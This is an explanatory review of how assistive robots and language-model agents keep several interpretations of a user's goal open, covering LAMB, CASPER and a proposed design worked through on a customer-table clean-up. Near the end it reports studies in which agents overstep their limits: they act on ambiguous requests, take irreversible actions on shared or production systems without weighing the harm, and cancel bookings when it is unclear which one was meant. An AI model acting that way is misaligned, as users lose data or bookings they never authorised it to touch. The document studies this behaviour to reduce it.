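A language model is too slow to respond to every joystick movement, so the system updates the weights in real time with simple arithmetic while the model prepares the next list of possible goals in the background. The list can shrink or grow as the situation changes. Many goals are plausible at the start, but few remain once the operator has opened the oven.

A system that draws up a new list also needs a way to handle the old evidence. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) had already described a particle filter that proposes new goals as it runs. The filter models how people guess which word someone is spelling with lettered blocks. If someone has stacked "ink", the filter may propose "pink". It scores each new word against every action so far, so a word proposed late can be compared fairly with the older ones.

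When Fu and colleagues' system makes a new list, it sets the weights from the proposal counts. Earlier movements seem to affect the weights only through the history that the model reads. In the example, a new round of proposals could drop the mug's weight from 83% back to 32%, and the robot would stop helping until the operator's movements raised it again.

Starting afresh does limit how long a mistake can last. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues included words whose first few moves were misleading. When the word was "mother", both people and the filter held on to wrong guesses such as "atom" and "custom". A simpler model that kept no earlier guesses avoided this but put too much weight on the latest move.

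### The 12-person study

Fu and colleagues recruited 12 people on a university campus, half of whom had experience with robots. They sat beside a table and used the arm for everyday tasks in three scenes, with 90 seconds for each task. Everyone tried four ways of controlling it:

- the joystick alone
- the new system
- CASPER, which settles on one goal and then takes over
- SAPS, which mixes the joystick with the output of a pretrained robot-control model

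Participants told SAPS their goal aloud, so it had information that the new system had to infer.

In the first two scenes, the new system and CASPER had the same library of relevant skills, and SAPS had been trained on the tasks. The new system succeeded more often and took less time than both, and it identified the goal more accurately than CASPER.

The new system started with no relevant skills or training for the third scene, and participants used it for three runs. On the first run, they had to do everything themselves while the system recorded their movements. A language model then used the recordings to write code for new skills. By the third run, the success rate was 100%, compared with about 67% for SAPS.

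Eleven of the 12 participants liked the new system best, and the other preferred the joystick alone. The study was small, but that result is too one-sided to be chance. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) reports a median sample of 20 for user studies at a leading conference on human-computer interaction. Eight participants ranked SAPS last.

However, the new system was no better than the joystick alone in success rate or total time. Participants did spend less of that time operating the controls, which matters to someone who finds a joystick tiring.

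Fu and colleagues' tasks may have been too easy to show a larger improvement. In *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 14 participants worked from a webcam picture with a 50-second limit. Their success rate with a real arm was 34.5% with unaided control and between 64.3% and 77.4% with the three versions of SAPS. Fu and colleagues' participants could see the table directly and had almost twice as long, so unaided control left less room for improvement.

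### Comparison with CASPER

*CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) also starts from a list of goals that a model proposes for the scene. A second model looks at recent camera images and picks the goal that best explains the operator's movements. The system runs this request several times in parallel. If enough of the answers agree, the robot announces its guess and the operator presses a key to accept or reject it. If the operator accepts, the robot carries out the whole step by itself and then returns control.

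CASPER is therefore slower to commit to a goal than the label "committing" suggests. It proposes nothing to the operator while the copies disagree, and Liu and colleagues found that removing this check increased wrong predictions. But it doesn't carry weights forward from one attempt to the next, and it acts on a single goal once the operator agrees.

The two studies of CASPER had different results. In Liu and colleagues' study of 13 participants, it succeeded in 88.9% of tasks, compared with 76.4% when participants controlled the robot without help, and took 218.5 seconds instead of 256.0. In Fu and colleagues' study, it often got the goal wrong, and participants lost time overriding it. Some complained that it "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal".

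The choice of model may explain part of this. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o and gave it camera images with the gripper highlighted and an arrow showing its path. Fu and colleagues ran both CASPER and their own system on gpt-oss-120b, which is text-only according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), so CASPER must have worked from written descriptions. In Liu and colleagues' tests, removing just the highlighting and the arrow lowered accuracy by 5.7% on average, and removing the images could lower it further.

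Liu and colleagues also tested a method that uses Bayes' rule to update a belief over possible targets from the gripper's distance to each object. It succeeded in only 45.0% of tasks. In one case, the gripper passed close to a box of sweetener, and this kind of method chose the box as the place to pour pasta. Maintaining a belief over targets helps little if the likelihood doesn't reflect common sense. Fu and colleagues' likelihood also depends only on movement, but their starting weights come from a language model, which would seldom propose pouring pasta into sweetener.

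The study can't show how much deferring the choice of goal contributed to the new system's results. Besides keeping weights on several goals, the system adds a little help, whereas CASPER takes over completely. It also doesn't interrupt for confirmation, and it learns new skills from corrections. Any of these could explain why participants preferred it. A cleaner test would compare two versions of the system with the same model, skills and level of help, one of which had to choose a goal at the start and keep it.

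### Helping with several goals at once

Fu and colleagues' robot tracks several goals but helps with only one, and only after that goal's probability passes 80%. Javdani and colleagues' robot can help before the goal is clear. For each possible movement, it works out how much effort each goal would still need afterward and averages these amounts, weighted by the goals' probabilities. It then chooses the movement with the lowest average. If two objects are both ahead of the hand, moving forward helps with either. If the hand is halfway between them, no movement helps with both, so the robot waits for the operator.

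The researchers tested this with people who used a robot arm to spear one of three bites of food, and compared it with a system that predicted a single goal before helping. That system took an average of 29.4 seconds to reach enough confidence in a goal, and it helped for only 31% of the time. The hardest part of the task was turning the fork to point downwards, which came at the start and was the same for every bite. The robot that acted on all the goals could do this immediately, much as an agent can copy the customer table before it is clear which clean-up the employee wants.

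Across 22 participants, the method that helped with all the goals had a higher success rate, took less time and needed less joystick movement. Both methods used the same robot, food and task, so this is better evidence for deferral than the comparison with CASPER. But the method that didn't wait for a confident prediction also gave more help overall, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these two changes.

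Participants ranked this method above the one that waited for a prediction, although they felt less in control. In an earlier, easier task of picking up objects, they were again faster with this method. They tended to prefer the one that waited, but that difference could be due to chance. One participant said, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own."

Javdani and colleagues also found a drawback to staying flexible. In a gift-wrapping task, a robot stamped boxes while a person tied ribbons around them. The robot that kept adjusting to the person's likely goals never came within 8 cm of their hand, while the one that predicted a goal and then acted was that close 0.44% of the time. But the second robot could plan an efficient movement to its chosen box, and it finished its own work sooner.

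## An agent that stores its hypotheses as vectors instead of text

GOOD, BALAR and REVOIR all write their hypotheses in words. *LAMB* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026), published in October, describes an agent that stores them as vectors, long lists of numbers that a language model can take as input directly. Its hypotheses are about the hidden state of the environment, such as which drawer contains a laptop, rather than the user's intent, which is clear from the instruction. The agent keeps competing explanations separate without writing them out again at every step, and an agent might do the same with interpretations of a request.

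### Shared facts and competing hypotheses

LAMB's memory has a *common* state, which holds what the agent has established, and eight weighted *delta* vectors, which hold the competing hypotheses. Suppose the agent has found nothing on the dresser, and the laptop may be on the bed, in a drawer or on a shelf. The dresser result belongs in the common state, while the deltas represent the remaining places. A written list of complete hypotheses would have to repeat the dresser result under each one. Training encourages this separation but doesn't guarantee it.

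The memory stays the same size however long the task lasts. A language model, Qwen3-8B, chooses each action using the goal, the latest observation, the permitted actions, the previous action and 12 vectors that replace the earlier history.

After each action, LAMB updates its memory in four steps:

1. It works out how probable the observed result was under each hypothesis.
2. A small network updates the common state from the action and its result, without using the hypotheses.
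3. Another network revises each hypothesis, taking into account how well that hypothesis predicted the result.
4. A scoring network computes new weights from the revised vectors.

The measure of how well a hypothesis did is relative to the others:

evidence for i = log p(result | common state, hypothesis i, action) − average of this logarithm over all hypotheses

Suppose there are only two hypotheses, "drawer" and "bed", and the agent opens the drawer and finds nothing. If the probability of that result is 0.1 under "drawer" and 0.9 under "bed", the evidence is −1.1 for "drawer" and +1.1 for "bed". Bayes' rule would turn equal weights into 10% and 90%. LAMB may produce different weights, because its calculation doesn't use the old weights and its networks learn from training how strongly to respond to the evidence.

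The content of a hypothesis can change too. In one task in the paper, an agent looking for a bowl shifts its hypotheses from drawers it has found empty to places it hasn't searched. Once it sees bowls on a desk, the hypotheses shown all place the bowl there. A tracker would delete the refuted hypotheses, but LAMB rewrites them, so it can return to a possibility it had dropped. However, nothing in the update stops all eight hypotheses from converging on the same wrong answer.

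The language model receives each of the eight hypotheses as a separate vector, adjusted to reflect its weight, along with four vectors from the common state. Averaging the hypotheses first would blur mutually exclusive alternatives, as it does in JPDA.

### The mug in the cabinet or the sink

Ding and colleagues illustrate this with a mug that is either in a cabinet or in a sink. LAMB treats "the mug is in the cabinet" and "the mug is in the sink" as two facts, and calculates the probability of any combination of facts as

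p(facts) = Σᵢ weightᵢ × Π p(fact | common state, hypothesis i)

Two beliefs can each have two equally weighted hypotheses but differ in how certain those hypotheses are. In the first belief, both hypotheses are vague and give each fact a probability of 50%. In the second, the mug is definitely in the cabinet under one hypothesis and definitely in the sink under the other.

| In the cabinet? | In the sink? | Two vague hypotheses | Two definite hypotheses |
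|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 25% | 50% |
| No | Yes | 25% | 50% |
| Yes | Yes | 25% | 0% |
| No | No | 25% | 0% |

Both beliefs give the cabinet and the sink a probability of 50% each, but the vague one puts half its probability on the mug being in both places or in neither. If the agent then finds the cabinet empty, the definite hypotheses imply that the mug is in the sink, while the vague ones leave the sink at 50%.

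The formula allows definite hypotheses but doesn't guarantee that the networks will learn them. Eight hypotheses can also be too few. If a mug could be in any of three places and a plate in any of three others, there are nine combinations. Trackers avoid this problem by putting independent uncertainties into separate clusters, but LAMB has no such clusters.

### Results in four environments

Ding and colleagues tested LAMB on household chores (ALFWorld), science experiments (ScienceWorld), a grid of rooms and locked doors (BabyAI) and a survival game (Crafter). For the first two, the score is the percentage of tasks completed within 30 actions. For the other two, it is the average percentage of subgoals or achievements reached.

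| Agent | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | BabyAI | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned, full history | 62.5 | 40.5 | 81.8 | 6.8 |
| AgentEvol | 88.0 | 39.5 | 89.2 | 39.1 |
| PABU | 86.5 | 61.5 | 89.6 | 32.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, full history | 97.5 | 72.5 | 86.3 | 50.9 |
| LAMB | 92.5 | 83.5 | 89.6 | 58.6 |

AgentEvol is a fine-tuned agent that reads its past actions and observations, and PABU keeps a short written summary of them. The clearest improvement is on ScienceWorld, where LAMB completed 167 of 200 tasks and PABU completed 123. LAMB and PABU tied on BabyAI. On ALFWorld, LAMB led AgentEvol by nine tasks out of 200, which could be chance.

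Gemini 3 Flash, with no training on the environment, completed 195 ALFWorld tasks to LAMB's 185. So the paper's claim that LAMB decisively outperforms frontier proprietary models is true in only three of the four environments. None of the three proprietary models tested was its maker's strongest.

The comparison also included two agents that keep their uncertainty in text. BeliefMem, which stores candidate records, completed 6% of the ALFWorld tasks, and Agent-BRACE, which attaches confidence labels, completed 30.5%. Qwen3-8B completed 24% with no special memory or training, so BeliefMem's low score is probably due more to a poor fit with the test than to a weakness of written hypotheses.

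### Removing parts of LAMB

To see which parts mattered, Ding and colleagues retrained LAMB without them and ran each version on the same 200 ALFWorld tasks:

| Version | Completed within 30 actions | Average actions |
|---|---|---|
| Full LAMB | 92.5% | 13.9 |
| No common state | 91.5% | 15.4 |
| No training to predict outcomes | 88.5% | 16.2 |
| No training on hidden facts | 86.5% | 16.7 |
| No hypotheses | 86.0% | 17.0 |
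| No memory passed to the language model | 80.0% | 19.1 |
| 12 vectors without the two-part structure | 46.5% | 31.4 |

LAMB completed 13 fewer tasks without the hypotheses, but only two fewer without the common state. The language model completed 80% of the tasks with no memory, so any memory has limited room to improve results on ALFWorld.

Ding and colleagues treat the last row as support for the two-part structure. However, that version did much worse than the one with no memory, so its vectors must have harmed the language model's performance, possibly because the training failed.

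None of these versions isolates the benefit of keeping several hypotheses separate, because removing the hypotheses also removes eight of the 12 vectors that the language model receives. A better test would average the hypotheses before passing them on, or train LAMB with just one. In another experiment with less training data, versions with 4, 8 and 16 hypotheses completed 87.5%, 89.0% and 88.0% of tasks, so the best and worst differed by only three tasks.

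### Steps, tokens and seconds

These are averages per ALFWorld task, including failed ones, with a limit of 50 actions:

| Agent | Actions | Input tokens | Output tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained, full history | 41.2 | 297,154 | 657 | 60.2 |
| AgentEvol | 15.2 | 19,185 | 351 | 12.3 |
| PABU | 13.2 | 5,037 | 499 | 42.0 |
| LAMB | 13.9 | 4,015 | 211 | 18.5 |

LAMB read 99% fewer tokens than the untrained model, but that model usually failed, so it took three times as many actions and reread a longer history each time. PABU is a fairer comparison. Although LAMB took slightly more actions than PABU, it read 20% fewer tokens, wrote 58% fewer and finished in less than half the time. PABU has to write out its memory at every step.

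AgentEvol was the fastest, at about 0.8 seconds per action, even though it read almost five times as many tokens as LAMB. LAMB took 1.3 seconds, probably because updating its vectors requires computation that token counts don't include.

### Adapting the method to user intent

During training, LAMB learns to predict hidden facts that the simulator supplies, such as where the mug is. A user's intent is harder to label, because no program can look up whether an employee who wrote "clean up the customer table" wanted duplicates merged. One solution is to start from a known goal. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) gave a language model a person's goals and had it answer questions as that person might. The resulting labels describe simulated users, and this method can't provide a correct label for a user who hasn't settled on a goal.

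LAMB did fairly well without training on hidden facts, so labels for intent may not be essential. It would still need feedback that distinguishes between the interpretations. Opening a drawer in ALFWorld shows whether the laptop is there, but a command to reformat dates in the customer table will succeed whatever the employee meant. If that result has a probability of 0.99 under every interpretation, the evidence is zero for all of them. The employee's reaction is more informative, because someone who wanted duplicates merged would object to a draft that changed only the dates. LAMB would have to learn to predict such reactions. It would also need examples of when to ask a question or show a draft, because it learns its actions by imitating an expert and doesn't calculate the value of a question.

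#### Reading the hypotheses

An agent with written interpretations can show them to the employee, who may notice that the right one is missing. A person can't read LAMB's vectors. Ding and colleagues found that the vectors differ from each other, but their test doesn't reveal what any of them represents. They gave the language model one hypothesis at a time and recorded the ten words or word fragments it most strongly suggested. On average, two hypotheses shared 74% of these at the model's first layer and 31% at the last.

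The simplest way to read a vector may be to use the part of LAMB that predicts hidden facts. If it were trained with labels for intent, a developer could use it to predict, from each hypothesis's vector, the probability that the employee wants duplicates merged. This would work only for questions that the training covered.

Other tools produce open-ended descriptions. *Activation oracles* are language models trained to answer plain-language questions about another model's internal vectors (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, *Activation Oracles*, 2025). Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one model to describe a vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). They applied the method to an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English messages in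 Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model's vectors encoded a hypothesis about the user, namely that their first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data.

The descriptions can also contain invented details and may be too vague to distinguish between interpretations. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that training never requires a description to rule out other accounts of the same vector. For example, "The user wants a tidier table" would fit reformatting, merging and deletion equally well. Activation oracles have a similar weakness. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a finding that about half of their free-text answers on safety tasks were too generic to check.

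Another option is to keep the probabilities outside the language model. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) uses a separate program that applies Bayes' rule to a list of named states and passes the result to the model. People can read these probabilities, but someone has to specify the states and how evidence affects them, much as the designers of the Hidden Information State system wrote an ontology.

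### Do ordinary language models already hold several readings?

An agent might not need a special memory for alternative interpretations if ordinary models already keep them open internally. There is good evidence that they can in narrow settings. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, studied fragments such as "After the politician signed the bill", where "the bill" may be what the politician signed or the start of a new clause. In two small models, internal features for both readings were active at once.

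Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku, reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They described a pregnant patient's symptoms and had the model choose one more symptom to ask about. The model represented both preeclampsia, a dangerous blood-pressure disorder, and gallbladder or bile-duct disease. It chose visual disturbances, a sign of preeclampsia. When the researchers suppressed the features for preeclampsia, the model switched to decreased appetite, which fits the other diagnosis. This is a single case, and their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

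*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that models track probabilities. The researchers gave six models long sequences of letters from random processes with hidden states. They could accurately recover the correct probabilities of those states from the models' internal vectors. Replacing this information with an unrelated belief made the models' predictions much worse, so the models were using the information. But their predictions took 5,000 to 10,000 letters to settle, which is more evidence than any user supplies about one request.

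An agent that blends several hypotheses into one input may lose some of them. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) found that QwQ-32B treated a weighted mixture of words almost exactly like the most probable word alone. The typical mixture was about as uneven as a 95–5 split between two words, so this was a mild test of blending. *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (2025) reports that a model trained to reason in vectors spread its evidence over three or four lines of reasoning, so training may matter. LAMB avoids the risk by giving each hypothesis its own input.

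A trace of an old reading isn't always a useful alternative, either. In *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, Xiang Ding (2026) gave models statements such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." In eight of nine models, the withdrawn day still influenced later predictions, and its odds relative to the correct day were roughly 2 to 10 times higher than in a control. A tracker keeps an unlikely hypothesis in case new evidence supports it, but here the user has explicitly ruled out the old value.

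None of these experiments tested competing interpretations of what a user wants. The evidence on that question is mainly behavioural. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models can to some extent recognise an ambiguous question when asked about it, but don't reliably show this in their ordinary answers.

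## Which tracking methods carry over to instructions

An agent that keeps several interpretations open needs a source of interpretations, a way to weigh them, rules for combining and dropping them, something that makes it act, and a plan for when none of them fits. The systems described so far handle these jobs as follows:

| System | Source of hypotheses | Basis for weights | Merging and pruning | What forces a decision | If none fits |
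|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trackers that decide at every scan | Rules, from reports in the gate | Distance, or detection and false-alarm rates | Keep one association or average them | End of the scan | Keep the prediction |
| Multiple hypothesis tracking | Rules, for every consistent set of origins | Motion and sensor models, over all scans | Merges similar hypotheses, deletes improbable ones | A limit of N scans | False alarm or new object |
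| Hidden Information State | Hand-written ontology | Recogniser confidence, fit with the prompt, earlier weight | Merges goals that differ only in an unlikely detail | Learned policy | Null act for unlisted speech, but no goals outside the ontology |
| Ordinary chat model | No list | No explicit weights | Old answers stay in the conversation | Its turn to reply | No set procedure |
| GOOD | Language model, after each exchange | Pairwise wins | Deletes repetitive lists and frequent losers | Score of 0.85 | "Something else" placeholder |
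| BALAR | Language model, one dimension at a time | Bayes' rule with estimated likelihoods | Deletes nothing | Probability of 70% or 90%, or no questions left | May add a dimension |
| REVOIR | Language model, five at a time | Consistency scores | Merges if one answer satisfies both; the model can drop entries | Asking is worth less than acting | The model can replace entries |
| Robot arm | Language model, until coverage reaches 0.95 | Match with joystick movements | Merges same action and object, drops goals proposed once | Weight above 0.8 | Returns full control |
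| LAMB | Eight learned vectors | Learned, using predictions of results | Rewrites the vectors | Every step | No explicit check |

Trackers generate and score hypotheses with fixed rules and a sensor model, while GOOD, BALAR and REVOIR use a language model to do both. GOOD, BALAR and the robot arm act once a hypothesis has a high enough weight, regardless of what the action is. The Hidden Information State system and REVOIR weigh the harm of a mistake against the burden of asking a question, but their mistakes, such as a wrong restaurant or a wrong answer about a film, are easy to correct.

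### A design for a text agent

A text agent could combine the most useful parts:

1. After each message, a language model reads the whole conversation and lists possible interpretations, including any it dropped earlier. The agent reserves some probability for goals that aren't on the list.
2. The agent stores established facts once, apart from the interpretations, and records whether each command worked.
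3. It keeps a separate list for each independent ambiguity.
4. It estimates how probable the latest message is under each interpretation, then updates the weights with Bayes' rule.
5. It merges interpretations that lead to the same result.
6. It takes any harmless step that all the interpretations share. Before any other step, it compares the expected loss from acting with the expected loss from asking.
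7. A separate program blocks irreversible commands until the user has approved them.

The shared record of facts comes from LAMB. Ding and colleagues found that on household tasks, 20% of PABU's actions were retries of failed actions, while LAMB made no such retries. They explain that PABU's written summary usually records an action but often not whether it failed. A written memory could fix much of this by also storing the outcome.

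The combination is a proposal, and none of the studies described here tests it as a whole.

### Running the design on the customer table

The employee has asked the agent to "clean up the customer table before the migration", and now adds that finance needs only this year's customers. Suppose 60% of people who wanted inactive customers deleted would say something like this, but only 5% of people who wanted either of the other jobs.

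| Interpretation | Weight before | Probability of the remark | Product | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reformat | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.22 |
| Merge duplicates | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.019 | 0.16 |
| Delete inactive customers | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.072 | 0.62 |

Deletion has gone from the least likely interpretation to the most likely. A pruning threshold of 0.15 would have removed deletion before the employee mentioned finance, leaving reformatting at 0.57 and merging at 0.43. The remark fits those two equally well, so it wouldn't have changed their weights, and the agent would have reformatted the table. A limit of two interpretations would have had the same effect.

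Pruning by probability is therefore a poor method to borrow for a short list of interpretations. A tracker has to delete hypotheses because it generates thousands, and each deletion discards a set of position estimates. An interpretation is only a sentence, so the agent can drop it from the active list, keep the text, and score it again on the whole conversation when a new remark makes it relevant.

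#### Why the agent should ask before deleting

In this example, answering one question is a loss of 1 for the user, a wrong reformatting is a loss of 5, a wrong merge 30, and a wrong deletion 200. The right action has no loss.

| Next step | Chance of being wrong | Loss if wrong | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reformat | 0.78 | 5 | 3.9 |
| Merge duplicates | 0.84 | 30 | 25.1 |
| Delete inactive customers | 0.38 | 200 | 75.9 |
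| Ask, then act on a reliable answer | – | – | 1 |

Deletion is the most probable interpretation but the worst one to act on. Deleting without asking makes sense only if the probability that the user meant deletion is above 99.5%. A second, independent remark as strong as the first would raise that probability to 95%, and the expected loss from deleting would still be 9.7.

The loss figures are invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. If the probability that the user meant deletion is 0.62, asking is better than deleting whenever a wrong deletion is more than 2.6 times as bad as having to answer a question.

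### Merging, deadlines and clusters

Trackers merge hypotheses that place the objects in nearly the same positions. Similar wording is a poor test for merging interpretations of an instruction. "Remove old customers" and "move old customers to the archive" sound alike, but only the first deletes records. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm merges proposals that have the same action and object. For a database, that method would put every deletion rule in one group, even if the rules had different cut-off dates.

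The agent can do better by running each script on a copy of the table and merging the interpretations that produce identical results. "Delete customers with no orders this year" and "keep only customers who have ordered since 1 January" would then count as one interpretation.

Merging interpretations that give the same result carries over well to instructions, but the agent should merge them only for the decision at hand and keep both descriptions. Their results could differ later. For example, a rule that keeps the newest address and a rule that keeps the address from the last order may give the same table today, but different tables next month if the script runs again.

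Decision deadlines need more adjustment. N-scan pruning settles each question after a fixed number of scans, but a user's next message may arrive in a minute or never. It makes more sense for an agent to decide just before the first step that would help under one interpretation and do harm under another. The agent can copy the table and count duplicates without deciding, but it has to decide before deleting records.

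Outside events can also force a choice. If the migration starts at six and the employee hasn't replied, the agent should take the action with the lowest expected loss, rather than keep the most probable branch as a tracker would. With the figures above, that action is reformatting, unless leaving the table alone would have a loss below 3.9.

Splitting interpretations into independent clusters is the tracking method with the best evidence that it carries over to instructions. Suppose the request leaves open the date format, which address survives a merge, and what happens to old orders. If each has three interpretations, a single list of complete interpretations needs 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 entries, while three separate lists need 9 in total. In REVOIR's breakfast experiment, splitting the belief this way raised the score by about 16 points when the prompt contained no examples.

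The hard part is recognising when ambiguities are connected. A standard tracker assigns each report to at most one object, but a single remark can bear on two ambiguities. For example, a remark that finance needs only this year's customers may affect old orders as well as old customers. The agent would then have to combine the lists for those two ambiguities into 9 pairs and keep the third list separate, making 12 entries in all. A tracker can detect a connection between two objects by checking whether their gates contain the same report, but an agent has to rely on a language model's judgement.

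The three operations in the worked example may not be mutually exclusive either. If the employee might want both reformatting and merging, each operation should have its own yes-or-no list.

### When the true goal is missing from the list

Suppose the employee wants the old customers left where they are and only this year's customers copied to the new system. The remark about finance fits that goal as well as it fits deletion. But if that goal isn't on the list, updating with Bayes' rule treats the remark as evidence for deletion alone.

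Researchers have studied the same problem in robots that learn from people. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) argues that tracking uncertainty doesn't help here, because the uncertainty covers only which hypothesis is right, not whether any of them is. It proposes measuring how well the robot's hypotheses can explain what the person did. The robot uses this measure, called "situational confidence", to decide how much to learn from a demonstration or a push on its arm. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), an earlier version of this idea greatly reduced unintended learning from irrelevant corrections, and the robot still performed well when corrections were relevant.

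The customer table shows why the check is necessary. If the agent had pruned the deletion interpretation, the other two would each have given the remark a probability of 5%. Rescaling would hide this, because the rescaled weights would be the same if both had given it 50%. However, the agent needs something to compare a low probability with, because almost any particular remark is improbable.

The agent can make that comparison by reserving some weight for unlisted goals. Suppose it starts with 10% on "something else" and reduces the other weights in proportion. If 20% of people with an unlisted goal would make a remark like the one about finance, the new weights are 52% for deletion, 18% for reformatting, 14% for merging and 16% for "something else".

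Because the reserve has grown, the agent prompts the language model for other goals that would explain the remark. Suppose the model returns the goal of copying only this year's customers. If that goal made up a fifth of the original reserve and fits the remark as well as deletion does, it receives about 10%, leaving 6% for goals that are still missing.

Chong, Mori and Reid give a formula for the expected number of objects that no scan has yet detected. If the expected number of undetected ships in an area is two, and a scan has a 70% chance of detecting each one, the expected number falls to 0.6 after the scan. Engineers can measure the detection rate. The closest equivalent for an agent would be to check finished conversations and count how often the user's eventual goal was missing from the agent's first list of interpretations.

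A reserve can show that something is missing, but not what. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* describes the same limit in a robot that learns less from corrections it can't explain. The robot doesn't identify the missing feature, and a single correction is too little data to learn one from. A text agent has an advantage because a user's remark, such as "only this year's customers", often names part of the missing goal. Even so, no method guarantees a complete list. The agent's questions should leave room for other answers, since a plain "no" to "Shall I delete the old customers?" wouldn't reveal that the employee wants a partial copy.

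### Likelihoods without a sensor model

Sensor data supports a tracker's likelihoods, but the 60% figure for the remark about finance is a guess. If the true figure were 20%, the probability of deletion would be 35%, and reformatting would be the most likely interpretation at 37%.

The decision to ask wouldn't change, because the expected loss from deleting would rise from 76 to 129. This suggests that the best available answer is to recalculate the decision with a range of plausible likelihoods. If the same step is best throughout the range, the exact numbers don't matter, but if the best step changes, the agent should ask or look for more evidence.

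Developers could also estimate likelihoods for common kinds of remark from records of finished tasks, if the records show what the user really wanted. There may be no such data for unusual requests, which would leave the agent with only the language model's judgement. Using a second model to score the interpretations would help only if the two models make different mistakes.

### Goals that change or form during the conversation

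A tracker predicts each object's new position before a scan, and the robot arm's language model similarly updates its list of goals as the situation changes. Fu and colleagues describe older systems with a fixed list as a special case in which the list is generated only once, at the start.

An agent also needs to give old messages less weight if the user may have changed their mind. Suppose the employee has clearly asked for reformatting, so the agent puts the probability of deletion at 1%. The employee then says that finance needs only this year's customers. An ordinary update raises the probability of deletion to only 11%. If the agent first allows a 10% chance that the goal has changed since the last message, and splits that 10% equally among the three interpretations, the same remark raises it to 35%. The right allowance for a change of goal is unknown, and a large one would make the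 agent forget instructions that still apply.

This doesn't help if the employee has never thought about inactive customers. A Bayesian update depends on what someone with a particular goal would say, but the employee has no such goal yet. GOOD lets the set of goals change, but Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) make "no claims of optimality or convergence" for it in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*. Tracking offers no solution, because an aircraft always has a position. The best an agent can do is let the employee choose among results on copies of the table.

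### Replies that depend on the agent's own words

An agent's question can change what the user says next, whereas drawing a track on a screen doesn't normally change the aircraft's path. For example, an employee who reads "Shall I go ahead and delete the inactive customers?" may agree without thinking.

Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests were probably reasonable. But if users approved 93% of requests regardless of their goal, an approval would provide no evidence about that goal.

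The agent can allow for this by estimating how likely a reply is given the exact question it asked, as the Hidden Information State system did. Suppose 90% of people who want deletion would agree to go ahead, but so would 30% of those who don't. A "yes" then raises the probability that the user wants deletion from 62% to 83%, and the expected loss from deleting is still 34.

A more specific question gives better evidence. The agent could state how many customers it would remove and ask the employee to choose between deletion, the other options and "something else". If 95% of employees who want deletion would choose it, but only 0.5% of the others would, that answer raises the probability that the employee wants deletion to 99.7%. The expected loss from acting on the answer is then 0.64, lower than the loss from asking again.

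This reduces the influence of the agent's wording but can't remove it. Someone without a settled preference may form one because of the options they see, and there may be no neutral way to present those options.

### Irreversible actions

A tracker can redraw the screen when it switches to a different interpretation, but an agent can't always undo its actions. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an irreversible action early in a task limits which corrections an agent can make later. For example, if the agent has permanently deleted the old customers' records, it can't merge the duplicates among them afterwards, even if it kept "merge duplicates" in memory as a possible interpretation throughout.

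Agents often fail to take into account how much harm a mistake would do. In Ji and colleagues' experiments, they acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would have had limited effects, and in 64.0% when the action affected a shared or production system and a mistake would have been permanent. The models included Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini, which are well behind the current best.

*AgentAbstain* also shows that agents have trouble telling when to stop. Liu and colleagues gave 17 models 263 pairs of tasks, each with one version the agent should carry out and one where it should refuse or ask. Ambiguous actions were one of eight reasons to hold back. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs, while an agent choosing at random would get at most 25%.

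Newer models do much better than earlier ones when search results reveal the ambiguity. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested requests such as cancelling "the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" when two reservations matched. Thirty-six earlier agents acted in 54% of runs when the search results displayed one reservation and a statement that there were two, and in 20% when the results displayed both. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra never acted in either case.

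But when the search returned only the first reservation, with no sign of another, the three newer models acted in 93% to 100% of runs. The instruction "Clean up the customer table" also looks complete, even though it can mean several things. Writing out those meanings might help in the same way as showing both reservations, although Zhao and colleagues didn't test that.

Telling an agent to be careful only partly solves the problem. When Zhao and colleagues added an instruction to do only what the user's words authorised, the rate under the count fell from 54% to 9%. But most of the earlier agents also became at least 20 points less likely to act when only one reservation existed.

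#### What to check before acting

Zhao and colleagues propose that an agent may act only if every assumption behind the action meets one of three conditions: the agent has seen that it holds, the user has settled it, or the agent tells the user about it while the action is still reversible.

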